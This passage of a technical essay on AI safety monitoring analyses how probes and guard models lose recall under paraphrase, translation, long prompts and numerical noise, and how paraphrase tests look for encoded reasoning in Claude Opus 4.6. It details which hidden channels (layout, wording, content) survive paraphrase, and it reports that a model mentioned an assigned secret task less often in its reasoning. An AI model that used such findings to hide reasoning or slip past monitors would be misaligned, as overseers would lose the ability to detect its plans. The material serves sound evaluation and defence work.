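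Outside testers could make such rules harder to bend. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its safeguards from within the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that the "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. As worded, the detectability claim includes no recall figure and no ceiling on how much recall may be lost under rewording, so Apollo and OpenAI could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the claim had failed.

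## Probes and text classifiers on reworded and translated material

Whether a monitor can stay within a ceiling of 12 or 5 points depends on how much recall it loses when people write in another style or language, or at greater length, without trying to evade it. Researchers have measured such losses for linear probes and for guard models, which are language models that label text safe or unsafe. Some monitors lost almost no recall, while others missed nearly everything.

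### How a linear probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. The developers start with a set of prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless. They run each prompt through the language model and record the activations at one layer near the middle. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a score for the token, and averages the scores of all n tokens in the prompt:

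score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds a constant to the score and uses a standard function to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that attacks score closer to 1 and harmless prompts closer to 0, but it does not change the language model. The developers then choose a threshold using prompts that the probe did not train on. Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

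Training a probe favours any weights that separate attacks from harmless prompts, regardless of which features they rely on. Suppose one activation is 1 when a prompt asks for an attack and another is 1 when a prompt is blunt, and every attack in the training set is blunt while every harmless prompt is polite. Probes with weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the attacks a score of 2 and the harmless prompts a score of 0. But they give a politely worded attack scores of 2, 0 and 1 respectively. With a threshold of 1.5, only the first probe flags it, even though all three fit the training data equally well. The same can happen with language or length if the attacks in the training set are mostly in English or mostly short.

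In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. They asked GPT-4o to write training examples, but the examples relied too much on particular words. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also ran a classifier that only counts words and discarded examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

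### Long prompts

A probe that averages its scores over tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt, even if its weights are good. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens has an average score of 4, and someone pastes it into a prompt with 899,900 tokens of harmless code that average −1. The average for the whole prompt is −0.9994, almost the same as for the code alone.

Kramár and colleagues found such a loss when they trained their main probes only on shorter prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or within very long stretches of code. The table compares some of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job.

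| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe's recall was 86% on short attacks and under 1% on long ones. The long attacks came from different requests, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Using the highest moving average instead solved the problem of missed attacks but caused false alarms. That probe flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

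The selected probe does better on long prompts because it scores short windows of text and takes the highest result. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't linear. Like Flash, it performed well on long prompts, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it missed about twice as many of the attacks that built up over several turns as Flash did. Using Flash for the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's scores were least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

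### Changes of style and wording

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's open Gemma 3 models to detect whether a model had been told to answer factual questions honestly or to lie. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, formal academic prose and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.000 to 0.759.

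Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data. When the training set also included four of the styles, the largest model's probe reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. But that experiment also used activations from the 34th layer instead of the 27th, and a probe trained on the 34th layer without any extra styles averaged about 0.92 across all eight. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer. Varied training data improved results further, particularly on sarcasm, where AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

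It is also uncertain what these probes detect. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie, and the probes performed just as well on these cases as on real lies. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the instruction to deceive, or the state it puts the model in, rather than successful deception. A probe that still works on pirate talk might therefore fail on a model that lies without being told to.

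Rewording the questions can be just as damaging. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that marks dishonesty, using models of five designs. The direction's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 held-out questions, whether the researchers swapped individual words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the questions into another language and back.

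*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much smaller fall, from 0.998 to 0.926, for a probe that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. But its paraphrases only add phrases such as "Simply put" before the same answer. The 0.998 was also measured on the probe's training data, so the score would probably have fallen somewhat on new questions even without paraphrasing.

More varied training data can't fix a probe if the language model no longer separates the two kinds of text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with true and false statements. They added typing errors, rearranged the clauses, or translated the statements into French and Spanish, and they trained a new probe on each version. On one set of simple statements, AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less like the text that the model had probably seen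 in training. Each probe had trained on the altered wording, so unfamiliar wording in the probe's test data can't explain the loss. However, the study concerns factual truth, and a model might represent harmful intent more robustly than obscure facts.

Unusual wording also causes false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports that deception probes often flag harmless sarcasm and recitation.

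### Paraphrase and guard models

Paraphrase can also change the verdicts of guard models, even though they read the text itself and can draw on the underlying model's full language ability. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models from three families. A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each response and filtered out those that changed the meaning. The guards gave each version a safety score from 0 to 1.

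Among responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36–75% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Among responses confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. The first range isn't a loss of recall, because one success among several paraphrases counts as a flip. It is closer to what an attacker with several tries could achieve than to what an average user would experience. Flips are also measured against the guard's own original verdict, which may have been wrong. The response "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received a score of 0.41, on the unsafe side of the threshold, so a paraphrase that moved it to safe would correct an error. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few responses were in the confidently unsafe group.

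Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. Flips became much rarer on ordinary paraphrases, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose slightly on average. They say the benefit carried over to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, but their figures for these styles are mixed. For Meta's Llama Guard 3, flips fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6% to 10% among confidently safe ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian, flips among confidently safe responses rose from 19% to 27%. On unfamiliar styles, the training seems to have reduced missed cases somewhat but increased false alarms.

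Changes of format can have similar effects. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions planted in material that a model reads. One classifier flagged 72% of harmless text once it was wrapped in JSON, a common data format. On computer code, another kept its false positive rate low but lost most of its recall.

### Translation

The most careful measurement of translation is in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026). Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at the company Kontext, tested 19 guards that judge an AI agent's next action before it happens, using 1,220 actions, 352 of them unsafe. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left the agent's actions and everything else the guard read unchanged, so this is a paired test of the kind described earlier. The table gives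 the change in percentage points for five of the guards.

| Guard | Recall, German | Recall, Amharic | False positives, German | False positives, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −3.1 | −7.4 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | −0.6 | −3.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.0 | +1.7 | +4.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

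The loss of 7.4 points, the largest in the study, amounts to about 26 more missed attacks out of 352. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a statistically significant amount of recall. Open guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions instead, and the frontier models changed by about one point at most. Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable, but it also gave the same verdicts when it did not see the request at all, so this stability is little evidence of how well it would recognise an attack written in Amharic.

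Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded the requests in English in six ways, including typing errors, terse and casual versions, and paraphrases by a person. For general-purpose models used as guards, this changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than a control that altered only the spacing. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged and counted a flip if any version changed the verdict, so the contrast between the two studies is smaller than it seems.

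The margins of error in the translation study may be too narrow. The 1,220 actions came from 589 agent runs, and the error calculation treated the runs as independent, although they used only 58 different requests. A few long requests accounted for most of the changes. When one of them was translated into Turkish, the share of actions a guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A different set of 58 requests could give noticeably different results.

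Recall can drop further when the material being judged is itself in another language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and tests it on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, a loss of 17.6 points of recall. With about 284 harmful responses in each language, the formula for the paired test would put the lower bound on the loss above 12 points however the misses in the two languages overlapped. That would refute a claim that the loss in Hindi is at most 12 points. The guard missed only about 7.5% across all 17 languages, so a ceiling on the average loss could hide the loss in Hindi. These are the developer's own figures for a guard that had already been trained on several languages.

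*SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards flag too few harmful prompts in languages other than English, so their accuracy stays high while their recall falls sharply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which a guard is more likely to classify text as unsafe simply because it is in a non-Latin script, which would raise both recall and false alarms.

The best evidence on how probes perform in less common languages is indirect. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured the average difference between activations on harmful and safe English prompts in three families of open models, then tested how much of that difference remained along the same direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, less than 10% remained, and sometimes harmful prompts moved the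 activations in the opposite direction. The highest figure was 27%, for Swahili in a Llama model. A probe whose weights followed the English direction would therefore see a much smaller gap between harmful and safe prompts in these languages. A threshold set on English would be unlikely to suit them, though the probe's recall can't be calculated from these results because it also depends on how widely the scores spread around their averages.

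### What the missing recall figures hide

None of these paraphrase or translation measurements gives recall at a fixed false positive rate before and after the change. Demirkiran and Ernstberger come closest, reporting both error rates at an unchanged threshold, but that threshold did not correspond to a chosen false positive rate. When a guard's recall and false positives both fall, as Nemotron Nano's did in Amharic, the guard may have become worse at telling attacks from harmless actions, or it may be giving everything lower scores. A separate threshold for Amharic would help only in the second case.

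AUROC is less informative about a monitor in use, because it averages over all possible thresholds and the monitor uses only one. Suppose the scores of bad and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.999 then means a recall of 98%, 0.983 means 75%, and 0.921 means 37%. The drop from 0.999 to 0.921 is only about 8 points of AUROC, but it lowers recall by 61 points. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, so the published AUROC figures can't be converted into a maximum loss of recall.

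McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the outside datasets they used for development, but in the final tests it caught just 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a monitor. All of these figures come from data unlike the probe's training set, so they don't measure how much recall it lost by moving from familiar to unfamiliar data.

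In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe's recall at a 10% false positive rate was 40.7% on one set of mathematics problems and 18.3% on another. The two sets contained different problems rather than reworded versions of the same ones, and the probe was predicting whether a solution was correct, so the result only suggests how steep losses from rewording or translation can be at a strict threshold.

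### Numerical noise

A monitor's output can also change when the text stays the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. A server that handles requests in batches may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which slightly alters the activations.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and numerical precision affected 768 probes, some of them nonlinear, on three open models. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Between runs, 0.076% of classifications changed when the probes read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed when they read the 20th generated token.

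Most of the difference arose because the model had generated different text. A tiny rounding error sometimes changed which of two almost equally likely words the model chose, and the text diverged from there. At the 20th token, about 0.15% of verdicts changed where the sampled tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they did not. The changes went in both directions about equally, so recall at a 1% false positive rate never changed by more than 0.34 points. At the highest numerical precision, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

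If rerunning identical prompts can move recall by 0.34 points, a monitor could exceed a 0.2-point ceiling on recall loss even when nothing has been reworded. This noise matters even when it cancels out on average. Suppose a company tests 300 bad cases, has the model generate its text afresh each time, and sees 2.8% of the verdicts change. That is about eight cases, perhaps four lost and four gained, for a net loss of zero. The upper bound in the paired test is still about 1.6 points, so the company couldn't establish a 1-point ceiling even for a monitor that loses nothing. Establishing a half-point ceiling would require roughly 3,000 cases.

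A company can avoid most of this noise by storing the transcripts and giving the monitor the same text in every run. But Khatri's tasks were easy, and he expects safety probes to be more sensitive because more of their cases lie close to the threshold. He also trained each probe only once, so his figures leave out the variation between training runs.

Other meaningless changes can cause more noise than rounding. In the translation study, the Turkish requests changed 9.3% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, a guard built for agents. That was 4.8 points more than the spacing control, which added a space at the end of a request and removed double spaces, so the control must have changed about 4.5% of the verdicts. A company should run a similar control on its own monitor before setting a ceiling.

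### A realistic ceiling for ordinary variation

The operator should still set the ceiling on performance loss according to how many misses they can tolerate. The measurements help identify which monitors might meet it. For a large language model used as a monitor, a ceiling of 5 points on English paraphrase looks attainable and is far enough above the noise to test with a few hundred cases. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mainly from one study, which reworded users' requests rather than the material being judged.

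A ceiling of five points on the loss also seems reasonable for translation into widely used languages, if the company tests each language separately. Nemotron Nano's results would not establish such a claim even for French, where it lost 4.5 points, because 352 cases are too few to rule out a loss above five. HaloGuard's loss in Hindi suggests that small guards may need a much higher ceiling in some languages, and the company may not be able to accept one. In that case, it should leave the language out of its claim and send text in that language to another monitor. False alarms matter too, since a 5-point increase, like the larger Nemotron guard's, would mean 500 more false alarms for every 10,000 harmless actions.

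For a linear probe trained on a narrow set of examples, the evidence doesn't support any upper limit on performance loss that a cautious operator would accept. Kumar's results suggest that a better choice of layer and more varied training data could change this, but someone would have to measure recall at the threshold in use. A drop in the probe's recall matters even when a stronger monitor backs it up. In a system like OpenAI's, where the reviewer sees a random 5% of what the probes let through, a fall in the probes' recall from 90% to 50% would lower the whole system's recall from at most 90.5% to at most 52.5%.

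## Using paraphrase to test for hidden reasoning: the Claude Opus 4.6 evaluation

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can lower the model's own performance as well as the monitor's. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems after reasoning in its own words, but only 60% when another model rewords the reasoning. The original wording may have carried useful information that the rewording removed. A monitor that reads the text for its ordinary meaning would have missed that information too, so the drop may be a sign of encoded reasoning. Anthropic used a test based on this idea to look for encoded reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

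### From rewording a model's reasoning to retraining on it

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had one language model paraphrase the beginning of another model's reasoning. The original model then continued reasoning from the paraphrase and gave its answer. Accuracy stayed close to what it was without paraphrasing on almost all the tasks, so the exact wording did not seem to explain why reasoning helped.

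This version may lower a model's accuracy by distracting it with unfamiliar text, even if nothing is missing from the text. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, saw this in exploratory work with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. A tester who keeps interrupting a model with paraphrases therefore can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from lost content or from distraction.

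Roger's main experiment avoids the interruptions by training fresh copies of the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers from a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. Roger took 10,000 maths examples from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model paraphrase the reasoning. Roger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told it to follow standard formatting rules, and discarded the roughly 10% of examples whose length changed by 25% or more.
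3. Take two copies of the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Train one copy to imitate the original reasoning and the other to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems and compare the share that each solves at the first attempt.

The procedure starts from the base model because a model would be most likely to develop an encoding during reinforcement learning. Only the copy trained on the originals can learn an encoding that the paraphraser removed. If that encoding helped the model solve problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should solve fewer of them.

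In Roger's experiment, the two copies had almost the same accuracy on MATH. The drop was slightly larger when the paraphraser worked through the reasoning in chunks, but Roger had not applied the length filter to those paraphrases. Two more copies, one trained to answer with no reasoning and the other after counting from 1 to 3,000, both did poorly. Those results matter because a model that doesn't need its reasoning would lose no accuracy when that reasoning is paraphrased.

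The published examples show that the paraphrases were not perfectly faithful. In one, the model correctly works out a trigonometric value and then double-checks it, but in the paraphrase it calls that value wrong. The copy trained on such text still did nearly as well as the other copy, so the procedure seems to tolerate some changes in meaning.

### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Opus 4.6, describes the same procedure on a newer model. Anthropic took 11,000 maths transcripts from reinforcement learning, all with written reasoning and no tool use. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning, with revised instructions that made it copy long passages less often than Roger's paraphraser had. Both copies of the base model then attempted AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, 16 times per question.

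Anthropic reports that the two copies performed very similarly, although the text gives no figure for the difference. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information in Opus 4.6's reasoning on maths tasks.

The test was small for this purpose. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and 16 attempts at the same question are not 16 independent cases. Suppose the difference between the two copies' success rates has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions. Chance alone would produce roughly that much variation if both copies solved each question four times out of five. The standard error of the average difference is then 15/√30, or about 2.7 points. Even if the measured drop were zero, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true drop would be about 4.5 points.

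Anthropic ran the test on a snapshot of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training, because repeating it on the final version would have taken too many resources. Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all, and most of the reinforcement learning had already happened. That seems a reasonable argument for applying the result to the final version, but a new model would need its own test. It is unclear whether Anthropic has repeated the test on later models. Another Anthropic report has a section on reasoning faithfulness and steganography, but that section may not include a rerun of the experiment.

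In a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, Anthropic uses the result to support its fairly modest belief that the model can't reliably reason step by step about a topic while keeping that topic out of the readable text. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. The report also says that the model does no worse at maths when a paraphrase replaces its thinking. That describes the 2023 experiment better than this one, in which Anthropic trained copies of the base model on paraphrases and did not replace the reasoning of Opus 4.6 as it worked.

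Anthropic expects the result to hold beyond maths because maths is among the subjects where encoded reasoning should help most. It also says that it doesn't train models to make their reasoning look a particular way, which removes one reason for a model to hide content, although the system card reports a technical error that let rewards depend on the reasoning text in under 0.01% of training episodes. These are decent reasons, but they concern encoding that improves a model's performance on its tasks. A model could instead encode text to hide a plan from a monitor, and it might have nothing to hide on a maths problem. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence for its broader expectation that Opus 4.6 doesn't generally put encoded content in its output.

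The test also can't detect what a model leaves out of its reasoning, because paraphrasing only changes what is written. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned an assigned secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

The test would also not detect computation unrelated to the content of the text. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 does slightly better on some problems when it processes meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, before answering. Both trained copies produce long texts, so they have the same opportunity for such computation and comparing them would not reveal it. Anthropic considers it a much smaller risk because the extra computation has to run almost entirely in parallel, rather than in steps that build on one another.

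### How much hidden content paraphrase removes

The procedure assumes that paraphrasing removes hidden content and leaves everything else unchanged. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and found it unreliable. They propose a different measure, the steganographic gap. They also describe Anthropic as the only leading AI company that has publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning.

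In their experiment, a language model hid one fact about each loan applicant in a summary of the application, then decided the application from the summary alone. They tried six ways of hiding the fact, or channels: two used the layout of the text, two its wording and two its content. With the hidden fact, the model decided correctly every time, whereas the applicants' finances alone would have allowed only about 70% accuracy. They tested two paraphrasers, one given fairly mild instructions adapted from Roger's and a more aggressive one told to disrupt every possible channel. The table shows how often the model still decided correctly after paraphrasing, and how often the aggressive paraphraser damaged the ordinary meaning of a summary.

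| Where the fact was hidden | Correct after mild paraphrase | Correct after aggressive paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrases with damaged meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, channel A | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Layout, channel B | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Wording, channel A | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Wording, channel B | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Content, channel A | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Content, channel B | 100% | 100% | 14% |

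The mild paraphraser fully disrupted only one channel and left the other five at 84% or higher. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four channels in the layout and wording but had almost no effect on the two in the content, as expected, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the content.

The figures may understate how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. A result of 38% is below the 50% that Anwar and colleagues treat as chance, so the paraphrases on that channel still carried information in partly reversed form. Reversing every decision would have given the right answer 62% of the time. In Roger's procedure, a copy of the base model learns from the paraphrases, so it could learn to read an altered signal.

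To measure the damage from paraphrasing separately, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them. The aggressive paraphraser lowered the accuracy of decisions from 69% to 66%, and the mild one lowered it to 67%. With the aggressive paraphraser, a larger drop on applications that deserved rejection, from 67% to 59%, was partly offset by a rise from 71% to 74% on the others. The paraphraser dropped or blurred figures that counted against applicants, and in one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones.

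A loss of 3 points is too small to explain the falls of 26 to 62 points on the layout and wording channels, so aggressive paraphrase clearly removed hidden information there. But a loss that size would be a serious problem in a test like Anthropic's, where the two copies might differ by only a point or two, because damage to the meaning could account for the entire drop.

The experiment does not show that Anthropic's test failed. The mild instructions came from Roger's 2025 work. Anwar and colleagues adapted them from maths to loan summaries and gave them to a different model. Anthropic's newer paraphraser copied less of the original text, so it may have removed more hidden content. Finding out how much more would require testing it on text with known hidden content.

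The content channels that survive paraphrase are also less alarming than they look, because any capable reader may be able to understand them. In another of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model conveyed loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. A model without the same training predicted those decisions equally well, with about 88% accuracy. A monitor might still overlook such a signal if nobody told it what to look for.

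### Two ways to misread the drop

A small drop in the model's accuracy could mean that there is no encoding, or that the paraphraser left the encoding in place. Anwar and colleagues add that the base model may fail to learn the encoding from limited examples. Both copies would then do equally well because neither uses it, even though the original model does. Roger mentions another possibility, that encoded reasoning helps a model discover good methods during training, which it can later carry out in plain text.

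Conversely, a large drop can occur when nothing is hidden. The paraphraser may have deleted a necessary step or used a style that is harder for the base model to learn. Roger also trained a smaller base model on reasoning with words deleted at random. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, whether he started from the original reasoning or the paraphrases. He calls this evidence ambiguous because the deletions might have broken a fragile encoding or made the text harder to imitate.

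Roger had acknowledged most of these problems a year before the criticism appeared, and the discussion under his post contains the nearest thing to a reply. When a reader asked how he could distinguish a failed paraphrase from an absence of encoding, a response that appears to be his agreed that this was a concern. It argued that the paraphrases had standardised and randomised the text enough to break at least 20% of any encoding in the syntax. On that assumption, hidden content could account for at most five times the measured drop:

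largest hidden contribution = drop in accuracy / share of the encoding removed

The response put this maximum at about 7 points, which implies a measured drop of about 1.4 points. Reasoning of any kind raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so hidden content would explain only a small part of the benefit. The response added that a drop of about 5 points on a future model would be very concerning. Multiplying that drop by five gives 25 points, which is half of a 50-point benefit.

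This is close to a ceiling on the loss, but it depends heavily on the 20% figure, which was a judgement based on reading the paraphrases. In Anwar and colleagues' results, if 50% accuracy counts as complete removal, the mild paraphraser removed less than a tenth of the signal on four of the six channels. On three of those, it removed nothing measurable, so the formula gives no maximum. The calculation also assumes that removing a fifth of an encoding removes a fifth of its benefit, which would be false if the model repeated the hidden information several times. According to the response, a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit.

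The same multiplier makes the size of the AIME test more worrying. If the upper bound on the drop for Opus 4.6 were 4.5 points, hidden content could be raising accuracy on those problems by more than 20 points. There is no particular reason to think it is, but the published description of the test does not rule it out.

### Control runs and a ceiling on the model's loss

A company could replace the assumed 20% with a measurement by running the procedure on text whose hidden content it knows. For example, it could take reasoning that hides nothing, plant a useful encoding in a copy, and put both versions through the same paraphraser and training as the tested model's reasoning.

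| Reasoning used for training | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, paraphrased text | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 75% | 72% | 3 |
| Same reasoning with planted encoding | 89% | 79% | 10 |
| From the model under test | 84% | 80% | 4 |

The 3-point drop on clean text measures the damage that paraphrase does to ordinary content. The planted encoding raises the score by 14 points, from 75% to 89%. Paraphrase lowers the encoded version's score by 7 points more than the clean version's, so it removes about half the encoding. For the model under test, subtracting the 3 points of ordinary damage leaves a drop of 1 point. Since paraphrase removes about half of the planted encoding, the best estimate is that hidden content adds 2 points to the model's score.

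Suppose the company has decided in advance that it can accept at most 5 points of hidden contribution. The ceiling on the adjusted drop is then 2.5 points. If the 4-point and 3-point drops each have a standard error of 1 point, the 1-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points and an upper bound of 3.3. The estimate is well under the ceiling, but the upper bound is above it, so the company hasn't established its claim. To do so, it would need about two and a half times as many problems, and more to allow for uncertainty in the share of the encoding removed.

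The planted encoding also shows whether the test works. If the copy trained on the encoded version does no better than the one trained on clean text, the base model has failed to learn the encoding. If the model learns the encoding but paraphrasing causes no extra drop in performance, the paraphraser has failed to remove it. In either case, the company should discard the test, even if its own model showed no loss. The test needs more than one planted encoding, because a paraphraser that disrupts unusual layout may leave word choices intact.

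The choice of paraphraser also needs a control. A commenter on Roger's post worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share an encoding with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserve it when paraphrasing. The reply conceded that the choice was not ideal, but said it would be very surprising if the older model could recognise and keep such an encoding. Opus 4.6 has a similar connection to its paraphraser, because Anthropic started Opus 4.6's training on reasoning written by earlier Claude models and used another Claude model to paraphrase.

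Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, give some reason for caution, since their results suggest that a paraphrase can keep the original meaning and still transmit an unrelated preference. They told a small OpenAI model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A copy trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from the same model without that instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles and under 4 points for three other animals. When a second language model checked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases, it rejected only about 2% as unfaithful.

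Gisler and colleagues tested whether a paraphraser passes on its own preferences, not whether it preserves another model's encoding, and they used the same model as paraphraser and learner. Their comparison with a neutral paraphraser is still worth adopting. A company could repeat its test with a paraphraser from an unrelated developer and require the adjusted drop to stay under the ceiling with both paraphrasers. It should also train several copies of the model on each set of texts, because two copies trained on identical text may differ by a point or more, and the company could mistake this for an effect of paraphrase.

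If the lower bound on the adjusted drop is above the ceiling, the rejection rule should require the company to withdraw its claim that hidden content contributes little. The company should not have to announce that its model uses hidden reasoning, because the controls may have missed some other kind of damage.

When the upper bound is below the ceiling, the company can claim that encodings of the kinds it planted contribute little to the model's performance on problems like those in the test. Schulz sketches a safety case that could use such a result, in which a developer argues that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor can catch dangerous reasoning once the model has written it. The paraphrase test bears on whether that reasoning is readable, but the developer still has to measure the monitor's recall. The ceiling on the model's loss doesn't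 give a ceiling on lost recall, because points on a maths test can't be converted into missed sabotage attempts. A hidden signal about a single decision, such as whether to begin an attack, could be very dangerous without raising the model's maths score.

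## Measuring what a monitor cannot decode: the steganographic gap

A hidden signal about a single decision may not change a model's maths score, but it should help a reader who knows the code to predict that decision. Anwar and colleagues based the steganographic gap on this idea. They give the same reasoning to one model that can decode it and another that can't, then compare how much it helps each model with a chosen task.

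### Why the usual detectors need innocent text

The classic picture of steganography has two prisoners planning an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden has to know what ordinary letters look like. Suppose 10% of innocent letters mention the weather, 30% of letters with a hidden message do, and the two kinds are equally common and otherwise alike. The warden's best rule is to stop every letter that mentions the weather, which gives the right verdict 60% of the time. In general:

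best accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in frequency for any yes-or-no feature of the letters, and it equals 0.2 in this example. If the prisoners imitate innocent letters perfectly, D is 0 and the warden can only guess. Anwar and colleagues point out that schemes for perfect imitation exist in practice.

Nobody can collect a sample of a model's reasoning that is known to be innocent, the way a warden can collect letters from people who have nothing to hide. Sorting the reasoning into innocent and steganographic examples would require the detector that the sample was meant to help build. Reasoning from another model is a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies between models and training methods. Some researchers instead ask a language model whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious or illegible, but hidden content can look ordinary,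 and odd wording like o3's may be a harmless by-product of training.

### Usable information and the gap

An enemy's encrypted message contains plenty of information about the enemy's plans in the sense of classical information theory, even if nobody can read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring how much a message improves the predictions of a reader with limited abilities. For a reader without the key, the improvement is close to zero. Anwar and colleagues extend this from predictions to any task with a score:

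usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

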